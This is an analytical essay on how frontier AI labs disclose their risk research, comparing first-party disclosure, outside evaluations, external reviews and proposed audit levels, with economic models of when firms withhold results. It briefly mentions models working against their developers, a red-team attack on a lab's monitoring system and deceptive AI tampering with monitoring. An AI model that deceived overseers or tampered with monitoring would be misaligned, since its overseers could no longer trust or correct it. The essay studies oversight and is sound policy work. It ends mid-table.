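# How frontier AI labs disclose risk research, and what is lost without independent audits or published audit results

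## Risk reports, outside tests and audits

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They study the dangers of their own models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or unintended behaviour, and publish a good deal of what they find. Outsiders have seldom verified this research, and when they have examined it, the lab often had a say in what they could publish.

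First-party disclosure is what a lab publishes about the risks of its own systems, based on its own tests. It can be accurate and useful, since few people know a model better than those who trained it. But the lab also has a product to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest, because the company that decides when its own system is too risky to release is also competing on speed and market position.

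### What labs publish

A system card is the report a lab publishes with a new model. It describes the tests the lab ran, the safeguards it added and, sometimes, what outside testers found. A safety framework covers all of a lab's models and sets rules in advance for when a capability requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual procedure as two assessments by the lab's own staff. In the capability assessment, staff check whether the model has crossed a threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon. If it has, the lab adds safeguards, and staff judge in a mitigation assessment whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

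A risk report is a periodic written argument about how much risk a lab's models and practices pose. In one from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Labs also publish research papers. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff trained the model towards dangerous skills to see how far a malicious user could get, and wrote up the experiment.

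Frameworks, system cards and risk reports need different checks. A framework is a promise, so checking it means finding out whether the lab kept it. The scores in a system card are measurements that someone else could repeat. A risk report is an argument, and repeating the tests can't show whether its conclusion follows.

### The early history, 2023 to 2024

In March 2023, ARC Evals, a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, ran the first outside tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, examining GPT-4 and Claude. Beth Barnes had founded the team in 2022 after leaving OpenAI. It became independent in December 2023 and took the name METR.

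OpenAI gave the testers limited access to GPT-4. They received several early versions but not the one OpenAI released, and they could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks). OpenAI admitted in the GPT-4 system card that the testers would need both kinds of access before anyone could reach a reliable judgment. METR later objected to calling this work an "audit". In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, that it had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and that nobody had formally expected its results to affect the release decision.

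In March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, METR had 20 employees and was still the only safety-testing organisation that had partnered with leading AI companies. Critics complained that year that even this partnership had lapsed and that the labs hardly used external evaluators. METR's dated list of evaluations has no entry between 17 March 2023 and 7 August 2024, which is consistent with the complaint. Defenders of the labs replied that no outside body could yet carry out a real audit. People at METR thought the labs' willingness to share access was the bigger constraint.

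Outside testing is now common at the largest labs. METR's list has 15 entries, 12 of them in partnership with the developer, and the latest, from September 2026, covers Claude Opus 5.5. In October and November 2026, METR also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups tested GPT-5 for long-horizon autonomy, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. Audits in the strict sense are still rare, and they depend largely on the labs' consent until Illinois's mandate takes effect in 2028.

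### Four kinds of outside check

In a third-party evaluation, an outside body uses its own methods to test a model within an agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning that they send inputs and read outputs as a customer would, and that evaluators seldom have more than a few weeks. OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside evaluators publish.

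In an external review, the reviewer critiques evidence and arguments that the lab has put together, and might not run any tests. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in October 2025, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR asked for more evidence, which it received in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review changed during the process.

In an independent audit, an outsider uses non-public information to verify a lab's claims and practices against a standard. The auditor, not the lab, decides what evidence is sufficient.

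An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Six METR staff started at Anthropic in this role in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, whose contracts give assessors less freedom. Embedding is a form of access and doesn't imply any standard of assessment, so an embedded team might conduct an audit or only run tests agreed with the lab.

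| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who sees non-public evidence | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party disclosure | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Third-party evaluation | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | Mostly the lab; the evaluator gets the model and sometimes a few documents | Often the lab, through a right to approve or redact |
| External review | The lab's own argument sets them; the reviewer can press further | The reviewer, as far as the lab shares it | The reviewer writes the review; the lab decides on cuts to its own report |
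| Independent audit, as proposed | The auditor, against a standard | The auditor, in more depth at higher levels of assurance | The board gets the full report; the public gets a summary that the auditor vouches for |
| Embedded evaluation | Depends on the contract | The evaluator, nearly as an employee would | Depends on the contract |

### One claim under each arrangement

A lab might state that its new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, which is almost the same sentence the Frontier Model Forum uses as its example of a safety claim.

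With first-party disclosure alone, a reader can check whether the conclusion fits the scores in the system card and whether the lab applied the threshold in its own framework, but little else. The reader cannot tell whether staff ran the tests as described, whether they left out a worse result, or whether the tested version is the one on sale. Trying the public product reveals little about this, because its safeguards may block the relevant answers. Labs also withhold, with good reason, details of how they think an attacker would proceed, because attackers could read them.

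A third-party evaluation gives readers evidence from a source other than the lab. Outside evaluators ran the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on GPT-5, and OpenAI gave biosafety testers versions of the model with and without safeguards. OpenAI also asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, and to score how much it would help people with different levels of skill. A high virology score does not show that someone could make a weapon with the model's help. A low score is also limited evidence of safety because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that the model can do.

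An external reviewer checks whether a lab's test scores support its conclusions. The reviewer considers whether questions about laboratory protocols capture what stops people from making a weapon, whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures anything beyond general microbiology, and whether the lab has treated a failure to find danger as proof of safety. OpenAI used this kind of review for gpt-oss because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat its worst-case training. Over several weeks, the reviewers read test outputs and recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest. Readers can learn from such a review how strong the lab's argument is on paper. But documents describe what a lab meant to do, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviewing them reveals little about how safeguards perform under stress.

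An auditor would check the paper's claims against the lab's practice, so readers would have to trust the auditor instead of the lab. For the weapons claim, the auditor would rerun a sample of the lab's biological tests, check that the model on sale matches the one tested, and confirm from internal records that the lab followed its own release rules.

An embedded evaluator could look for what never reached the documents, such as an abandoned test or a biologist's dissent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its assessors may receive source code, training and evaluation data, and discussions with the responsible researchers. Embedded evaluation of biological weapons risk is still hypothetical at OpenAI. The work ITPro describes for the four organisations concerns models working against their developers, the monitoring of models, the training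 that shapes their behaviour, and gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

### A missing check or a withheld result

The public lacks independent evidence for a claim when nobody has checked it independently or when the results of a check have stayed private. Both problems affected the GPT-4 tests of 2023, because the testers lacked the access they needed for a proper check and had no right to publish what they found.

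If a system card mentions no outside test, readers can't tell from the card whether there was none or whether the lab did not clear the results for publication. A lab may also have a silent exit, the option to leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part. Even when a lab does mention outside tests, that may not help much. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often refers to third-party assessments without naming the assessors, so nobody can ask them what they saw or whether they are free to talk.

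The main reason to distinguish a missing check from a withheld result is that they have different remedies. A missing check requires access, money and competent auditors. A withheld result requires publication rights, the contract terms that set what an evaluator may publish and who must approve it. A lab could open every file to an auditor without the public learning anything, or give full freedom to publish to an evaluator who has seen nothing of interest.

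Labs are justified in withholding some information. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that publishing parts of its safety evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, and that evaluators should therefore see the material and share reasoned conclusions about it. Brundage and colleagues accept such reasons but think they fall far short of explaining how little labs report. Outsiders cannot judge whether a particular omission is justified, because they cannot see the missing passages.

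An evaluator that has read the redacted material can partly make up for its absence by publishing a redaction statement, which tells readers whether the material mattered to the evaluator's conclusions, though not what it was. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, no participating company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. In its March 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) had the unredacted text and judged the company's redactions against four criteria.

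### What would count as an audit

Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) give the fullest account of what an audit of a frontier lab should be. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and then founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes independent audits but does not intend to conduct them (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess models, so they know the current arrangements first-hand but also have an interest in more of this work being done.

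They define a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. This excludes a lot of work that people loosely call auditing. A university group that probes a public chatbot doesn't qualify because it has no inside information. A firm that measures a model's hacking skill before release may have inside access, but its work is an evaluation rather than an audit unless it also verifies a claim or applies a standard.

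The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead readers about the company, a mistake it calls an abstraction error. For example, a lab's flagship product may refuse every question about pathogens while an internal version, or one adapted for a particular customer, has weaker safeguards. Passing the flagship would be accurate but may still give readers the wrong idea of the company.

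Since audits vary in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. In the table below, gray-box access means a partial view of a model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access means a view of its full weights and internal activity.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What can still escape the auditor | Estimated readiness, as of January 2026 |
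|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; internal safety documents; incident records; staff interviews | Problems in areas that nobody sampled; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
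| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss fraud; only AAL-3 and AAL-4 aim to detect a company that is lying. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels, though it calls these figures very uncertain. These sums are small compared with what the companies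 spend on computing.

The paper states that frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, does not yet exist. But it also counts METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, while granting that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. The stricter usage, under which audits begin at AAL-2, seems better. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and people want audits so that they don't have to rely on that trust.

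The same paper finds that the best AI assessments fall short of normal practice in other industries in several ways. Certification in aviation or nuclear power takes months, whereas AI evaluators often have only weeks or days. Financial auditors follow common professional standards, and in the United States a public oversight board inspects their work. AI evaluators negotiate a separate confidential contract for each assessment, and no comparable body inspects them. Their findings describe a model on one date, although labs change their systems constantly. The evaluators look mostly at models and rarely at how a company makes its decisions, and they depend on the lab's goodwill to be invited back. The comparison rests partly on published work and partly on the authors' own experience, which outsiders cannot easily check.

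Some of the paper is already out of date. According to the paper, evaluators rarely, if ever, saw a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Weeks later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for a pilot assessment. Evaluators' access has improved faster than their independence. In October 2026, experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* were still worried that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers.

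A full audit would also keep some information from the public. Under the proposal, the complete report would go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, along with the auditor's statement that any summary the company publishes is fair. Arbitrators would settle disputes over what to cut. The auditor's reasons and evidence could therefore stay inside the company even when the audit was thorough.

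## What silence tells outsiders, in theory

Outsiders can draw conclusions from a lab's silence about a test, but how much they can conclude depends largely on whether they know the test took place. Economists have studied this problem as "voluntary disclosure" since the early 1980s, usually in the context of sellers and buyers or managers and investors. The same reasoning applies to a lab deciding whether to publish an audit result.

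### When everyone knows that a result exists

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether a seller can profit by keeping quiet about a poor product. His example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or print something vague, such as "at least six apples", but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples later. Buyers who read "at least six" conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being silent or vague, so he prints the true number.

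Suppose a test gives a lab's model a safety score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with every score equally likely. Everyone knows the lab has run the test, and the lab wants outsiders to think as well of its model as possible. Trusting outsiders would at first assume that a silent lab has the average score, 0.5, so every lab above 0.5 gains by publishing. The labs still silent then score between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders lower their estimate to 0.25, and labs between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing too. That cuts the estimate to 0.125, and after ten rounds it is below 0.001. *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding* (Jiang, 2023) goes through the same sequence with the values of firms. Economists call this process unravelling. In the end, only a lab with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

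The rounds only help explain the result, and a shorter proof omits them. Smith, in the Stanford lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, supposes that firms valued below some cut-off stay silent. Outsiders then value a silent firm at the average of all firms below the cut-off, which is less than the cut-off. A firm just below the cut-off would therefore do better by publishing, so the cut-off can't stay where it is.

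Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The salesman can always report everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. A rational buyer's opinions are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

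If this held for AI labs, a law against lying would make compulsory disclosure unnecessary. But Milgrom himself pointed out that his argument works only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a version in which the buyer doesn't know how much data the salesman has, but did not work it out.

### When outsiders do not know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. In the Dye model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report, and a manager with nothing to report can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for those with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure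 of Information Endowment of Managers*, and the formula below follows from their equation for the cut-off.

Take the same safety scores, but let a lab have a result only with probability p. Outsiders know p, but not whether this particular lab has a result. Labs publish scores above a threshold x* and withhold the rest. The silent labs then include:

- labs with no result, a share 1 − p of all labs, whose average safety is ½;
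- labs with a result below the threshold, a share p·x* of all labs, whose average score is x*/2.

Outsiders value a silent lab at the weighted average of these groups:

V = [(1 − p)·½ + p·x*·(x*/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x*]

A lab that scores exactly x* gets x* if it publishes and V if it stays silent. At the threshold it must be indifferent, so V = x*. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

p·x*² + 2(1 − p)·x* − (1 − p) = 0

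Its positive solution is:

x* = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

For p = 0.5, √(1 − p) is about 0.707, so x* = (0.707 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.41. A lab that scores 0.3 stays silent, and outsiders treat it as if it had scored 0.41. The formula also gives the share of labs that stay silent, √(1 − p), and the share of silent labs that are hiding a result, 1 − √(1 − p).

| Probability that a lab has a result (p) | Threshold, and outsiders' estimate of a silent lab (x*) | Share of all labs that are silent | Share of silent labs that are hiding a result |
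|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As p approaches 1, the threshold falls to 0 and unravelling returns. When p is close to 0, labs can hide almost every below-average result with little damage to their reputation.

Outsiders in this model judge labs correctly on average but misjudge individual ones. At p = 0.5, a lab that never ran the test loses almost 0.09 compared with the 0.5 it would get if it could prove it had no result, while a lab that scored 0.1 gains about 0.31 by staying silent. As more labs run the test, the share of all labs hiding a bad result rises until p reaches 0.75, when it is a quarter, and then declines.

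A good reputation also makes it easier to withhold results. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, shows that when investors expect better news from a firm, they judge its silence less harshly, and its threshold for disclosure rises. A trusted lab could therefore hide a result that a distrusted lab would publish.

### What the public learns from the announcement of an audit

Suppose again that p = 0.5 and a lab is silent, so outsiders estimate its score at 0.41. The auditor then announces that it has audited the lab, but says nothing about the findings. If the lab could have published the result and still does not, its score must be below 0.41, and scores in that range average 0.21. The announcement therefore halves outsiders' estimate, even though the findings are still confidential. A lab that expected the announcement would have known that outsiders would not mistake it for an unaudited lab, and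 would have published anything but the worst result.

Unaudited labs also gain if outsiders learn that they have had no audit. Outsiders then stop suspecting them of hiding one and raise their estimate from 0.41 to 0.5. A public register of completed audits would give readers a good deal of information without revealing technical secrets.

This works only if the decision to announce an audit doesn't depend on its result. A lab that can see the results before deciding which audits to mention will mention the flattering ones. Letting participants withdraw without public notice, as METR did in its 2026 pilot, has a similar effect.

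The lab must also be free to publish. If a contract or security rule keeps every finding confidential, good or bad, people can't infer anything about the result from the lab's silence. Their estimate stays at 0.5, and they learn only that an outsider has looked. If the lab has a right to approve publication, its silence is more informative, because it could have approved it.

The meaning of silence has probably changed since 2024. Outside tests were so rare then that a reader who saw no result had little reason to think one existed. With more testing, a result is more likely to exist (p is higher), so a missing one is more suspicious. Jiang describes a similar effect in financial markets. As an earnings announcement approaches, investors become surer that managers know the figures, and firms become more likely to disclose bad news.

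### Assumptions that fail for AI labs

In these models, outsiders know that a result exists and can check what a firm publishes. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A lab's claim that its model gives "no meaningful help" with biological weapons is closer to the doctor's claim. If outsiders don't believe good results, the safest labs gain little by publishing them, and unravelling never starts. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, suggest that a firm could have "a reputable independent entity" attest to its test results. Besides uncovering problems, independent audits would therefore make good results credible, which would give outsiders a reason to distrust silence.

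Grossman proposes warranties for qualities that nobody can verify. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down, so a seller who refuses a full warranty reveals that the car is badly built. Warranties are poorly suited to catastrophic risk because no lab could compensate everyone harmed by an engineered pandemic.

A firm may also stay silent because publishing has a cost. In a model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, which Jiang presents, everyone knows that the firm has a result, but disclosing it costs c. The firm publishes only if the result is good enough for the gain to cover that cost. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A firm at the threshold T gets T − c if it publishes and T/2, the average score of silent firms, if it does not. The two are equal at the threshold, so T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps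 every score below 0.2 private.

Help to attackers and the loss of commercial secrets are both costs of this kind. Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that it assumes the cost is the same however good or bad the news. For dangerous capabilities, the cost probably varies. An account of how an AI model helped with a weapon is most useful to an attacker when the model helped a lot. The labs with the worst results then have both the best justification for secrecy and the strongest motive for it, and outsiders can't tell which explains a lab's silence.

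Competition can lead firms to withhold even good results. V. Joseph Hotz, an economist at Duke University, and a co-author describe markets in which the maker of a high-quality product may stay silent although disclosure is free, because better-informed buyers would become more sensitive to price and firms would have to compete harder and earn less. In such markets, silence is weak evidence of a bad result.

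The models also rely on the assumption that a bad opinion hurts the firm. Investors pay less for a firm they distrust, but an AI lab's customers mostly pay for a model's usefulness, and a catastrophe would also harm people who had never bought anything from the lab. A lab may therefore survive suspicion that would ruin a seller of apples. Many customers won't be suspicious, because they don't know there is a risk to ask about. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist that becomes less likely to disclose a product's harmful effects as the share of unaware consumers grows.

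Readers also have limited time. Milgrom analysed a case in which a salesman has N pieces of data and the buyer can take in only k of them. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. A reader of a system card should probably make the same assumption. But unlike Milgrom's buyer, who knows N, that reader seldom knows how many tests the lab ran.

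Because so many assumptions are in doubt, the thresholds in the table show the direction of an effect and are not predictions about any lab. Managers publish more bad news than these models can explain, according to research Smith cites. He suggests they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they stay silent. Labs sometimes publish unflattering facts too, as OpenAI did when it described the limits of the outside tests of GPT-4.

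### Certifiers that choose how much to reveal

If a certifier examines the lab and decides what to tell the public, it may also withhold information, because it has its own interests. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that finds out the quality of a seller's product and chooses how much of it to reveal. In the class of markets he considered, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

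The safety scores illustrate why. Suppose that labs know their own scores and that buyers pay a price equal to their estimate of the score. If the certifier publishes exact scores for a fee, the fee acts like the disclosure cost c above, so only labs scoring above twice the fee will pay. At the most profitable fee, 0.25, half the labs pay and the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per lab in the market.

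Now suppose the certifier publishes only a pass, with a bar so low that nearly every lab clears it. Buyers assume that a lab without the pass is the worst, worth about 0, and that a lab with the pass is average, worth about 0.5. Nearly every lab will therefore pay almost 0.5 to avoid looking like the worst. Buyers learn almost nothing from the pass, but the certifier earns about four times as much as before.

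Certificates of this kind are common. *Coarse Grades* reports that certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. It also compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which is required for large appliances, gives the exact energy use and expected cost.

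Unlike Lizzeri's sellers, who know their own quality, a lab often doesn't know how dangerous a model is until someone tests it. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who starts out uninformed and can pay for a test and then disclose the result. In this model, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose the information provided. A public authority could improve matters by raising the standard for passing.

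A lab could likewise satisfy its critics by saying only that outsiders have assessed its model. Readers would learn more if the lab also named the standard and the level of assurance, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit summaries. Otherwise, readers can't tell a demanding audit from one that every lab passes.

Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation. That is less reassuring for AI, because the labs choose their own reviewers and might prefer those who reveal less. His model also assumes that certifiers seek profit, which not every evaluator does. METR is a nonprofit, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But even an evaluator that doesn't need a lab's fees needs access, which the lab can withhold as easily as money. Economists have run field experiments on how auditors behave when the firms they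 inspect no longer choose and pay them, and these are better evidence on this point than theory.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The main objection to making labs publish everything they find, including bad results, is that they might then look for less. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) argue in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result. The seller can't prove otherwise, so it may as well run the test and publish. Under a duty to disclose, silence means that the seller has no result, so buyers have no reason to suspect a bad one.

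The same scores show how large the effect could be. Suppose a lab cares only about outsiders' estimate of its safety. If disclosure is mandatory and every lab complies, outsiders put an untested lab at 0.5. A lab that tests must publish its score, which will also average 0.5, so it won't test if testing costs anything. If disclosure is voluntary and outsiders put a silent lab at 0.41, a lab that tests can publish a score above 0.41 and hide one below it. Outsiders' estimate of it then averages about 0.59. Because the lab can hide bad results, the test is worth running as long as it costs less than 0.17 on the same scale.

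Polinsky and Shavell built a fuller model, in which testing costs some firms more than others and each firm sets its own price. A firm may still test when disclosure is compulsory, because knowing the risk helps it choose a better price, but the information is worth less to it than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Polinsky and Shavell show that either regime can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, since buyers can avoid products found to be risky. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, so buyers hear more good news. It is better for society when the extra good news is worth more than the bad news that firms suppress, as long as the additional tests don't cost too much.

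Good news about safety matters less for catastrophic AI risk than in Polinsky and Shavell's model, where it is valuable because more people buy a product that is safer than they feared. If an AI model might help someone build a weapon, the public could lose much more from hidden bad news than it could gain from extra reassurance. Labs also have reasons to test besides publicity, since they need to know which safeguards to add and testing is part of their own safety frameworks. The conclusion that a lab would never test if it had to disclose the results depends on ignoring those reasons.

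Polinsky and Shavell also accept that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out, it should make them disclose it, but they doubt whether regulators know enough. American rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer. A law that requires an audit, as Illinois's will from 2028, would stop a lab from avoiding examination altogether, but the lab could still be half-hearted in its own tests. An evaluator can nearly always push a model harder, with better tools or further training, and a lab that must publish the result has a reason to stop early. An auditor should therefore check how hard the lab tried to find dangerous behaviour and whether it reported what it found.

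A duty to disclose is also hard to enforce without audits. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can determine, at least some of the time, whether a firm has a result. If it can't, a lab with a bad result can claim that it never ran the test. Despite the law, outsiders then can't tell whether the lab is hiding a result or has none, as in Dye's model.

Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, would also change the incentives. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, consumers then receive full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, the original dilemma remains. The strict liability result depends on full compensation, and the harm from a large enough disaster would exceed what any lab could pay.

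Another answer is to disclose in tiers, with full results for a small group and less detail for everyone else. METR's June 2025 essay, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, sets out its views on the information outsiders need to see frontier AI risk clearly. An earlier METR post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argues that labs owe some transparency even about unreleased models, but need not share everything, because transparency sometimes conflicts with security. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed preliminary reporting tiers for tests of biological risk.

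Tiered disclosure could make labs less reluctant to test, because a bad result does less damage to a lab's reputation if only a regulator or an auditor reads the details. The model by Li and colleagues gives this some support, since the firm in it discloses more when it can target the information at people who already know about the risk, without alarming the rest. The drawback is that this openness depends on keeping unaware consumers uninformed. A regulator that can delay a release is also at least as threatening to a lab as the public is, so a lab might still prefer not to know. For tiers to help the people in the lowest tier, those people would at least have to learn that a test took place, who ran it, and whether the lab has withheld the result.

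## What counts of published safety documents show

Labs rarely publish enough detail for readers to check their safety claims. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released alongside each claim. Just 21% were directly verifiable.

### Claims that readers can check

Chaudhury scored the claims with a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Most failures came from ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, or a lack of access to the context in which the lab ran the test. A claim that fails may still be true, but readers have to trust the lab.

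The claim that a model gives "no meaningful help" with biological weapons could fail in all of these ways. Readers don't know how much help would be "meaningful". If the lab reports a test score but leaves out how many attempts the model had at each question, or which tools it could use, nobody can repeat the test. Even with full instructions, an outsider would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions, and labs give those versions only to testers they choose. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at these failures. Labs could fix vague wording and missing procedures by writing more carefully, but readers without access to such a model need someone else to check the claim.

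The study is a proof of concept with a small sample. The 21% represents 13 of 61 claims, and even if those 61 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The study can't be used to rank labs, because it covers only about five claims per creator. A lab could also raise its share without adding any evidence, by leaving out unverifiable claims. If the creators had left out 30 of them, the figure would have doubled to 42%.

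A larger count found more support for claims, though safety claims had less support than average. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule used a three-point scale aligned with OECD policies to rate the support for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% had no support. Among the safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no support.

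Mahule's figures are a weaker guide to frontier labs in particular. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers of all kinds share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. HELM's reports describe tests by outsiders, so the sample mixes developers' own disclosures with independent measurements. Mahule repeatedly resampled the data to get a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims. That range accounts for chance in the selection of claims but not for the possibility that another scorer would have judged them differently.

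Researchers can also disagree about what counts as a claim. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to pick out 178 candidate statements from model documents. Three of the authors then read each one independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. They accepted 56 as safety claims, about a third of the statements the software had picked out.

The same paper then examines which claims an outsider could test by sending prompts to the model and reading its answers. It excludes claims that depend on internal information outsiders can't access, on an evaluation that nobody can reproduce through the model, or on one component alone, such as a guardrail (a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers). For example, a customer couldn't check a lab's claim that its filter catches 95% of dangerous requests, because the customer sees only the combined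 behaviour of the filter and the model and can't tell which of them refused.

Some conclusions would remain uncertain even if outsiders could repeat every test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes descriptive claims from normative ones. A benchmark score is descriptive, while the claim that a model is safe enough or its safeguards are adequate is normative. A system card full of reproducible scores could therefore do well in a count of verifiable claims even though its main conclusion, that the model is fit for release, is a matter of judgment.

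### Grades for outside testing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of individual claims. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition of the index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. Institute staff compiled public documents and companies' survey answers into grading sheets. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A+ to F in the domains they knew best.

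Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed or how much a lack of outside testing lowered a company's grade. Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28, for example, appears as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text.

Three of the six indicators for risk assessment concern outsiders. One is whether a company commissioned independent experts to verify its dangerous-capability tests and judge its interpretation of them. On the grading sheet, the entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned".

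Outside testing before release is more common. The table below lists who tested each company's flagship model and the company's risk assessment grade. The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company and model in 2026 | Outside testers before release | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | B | C+ |
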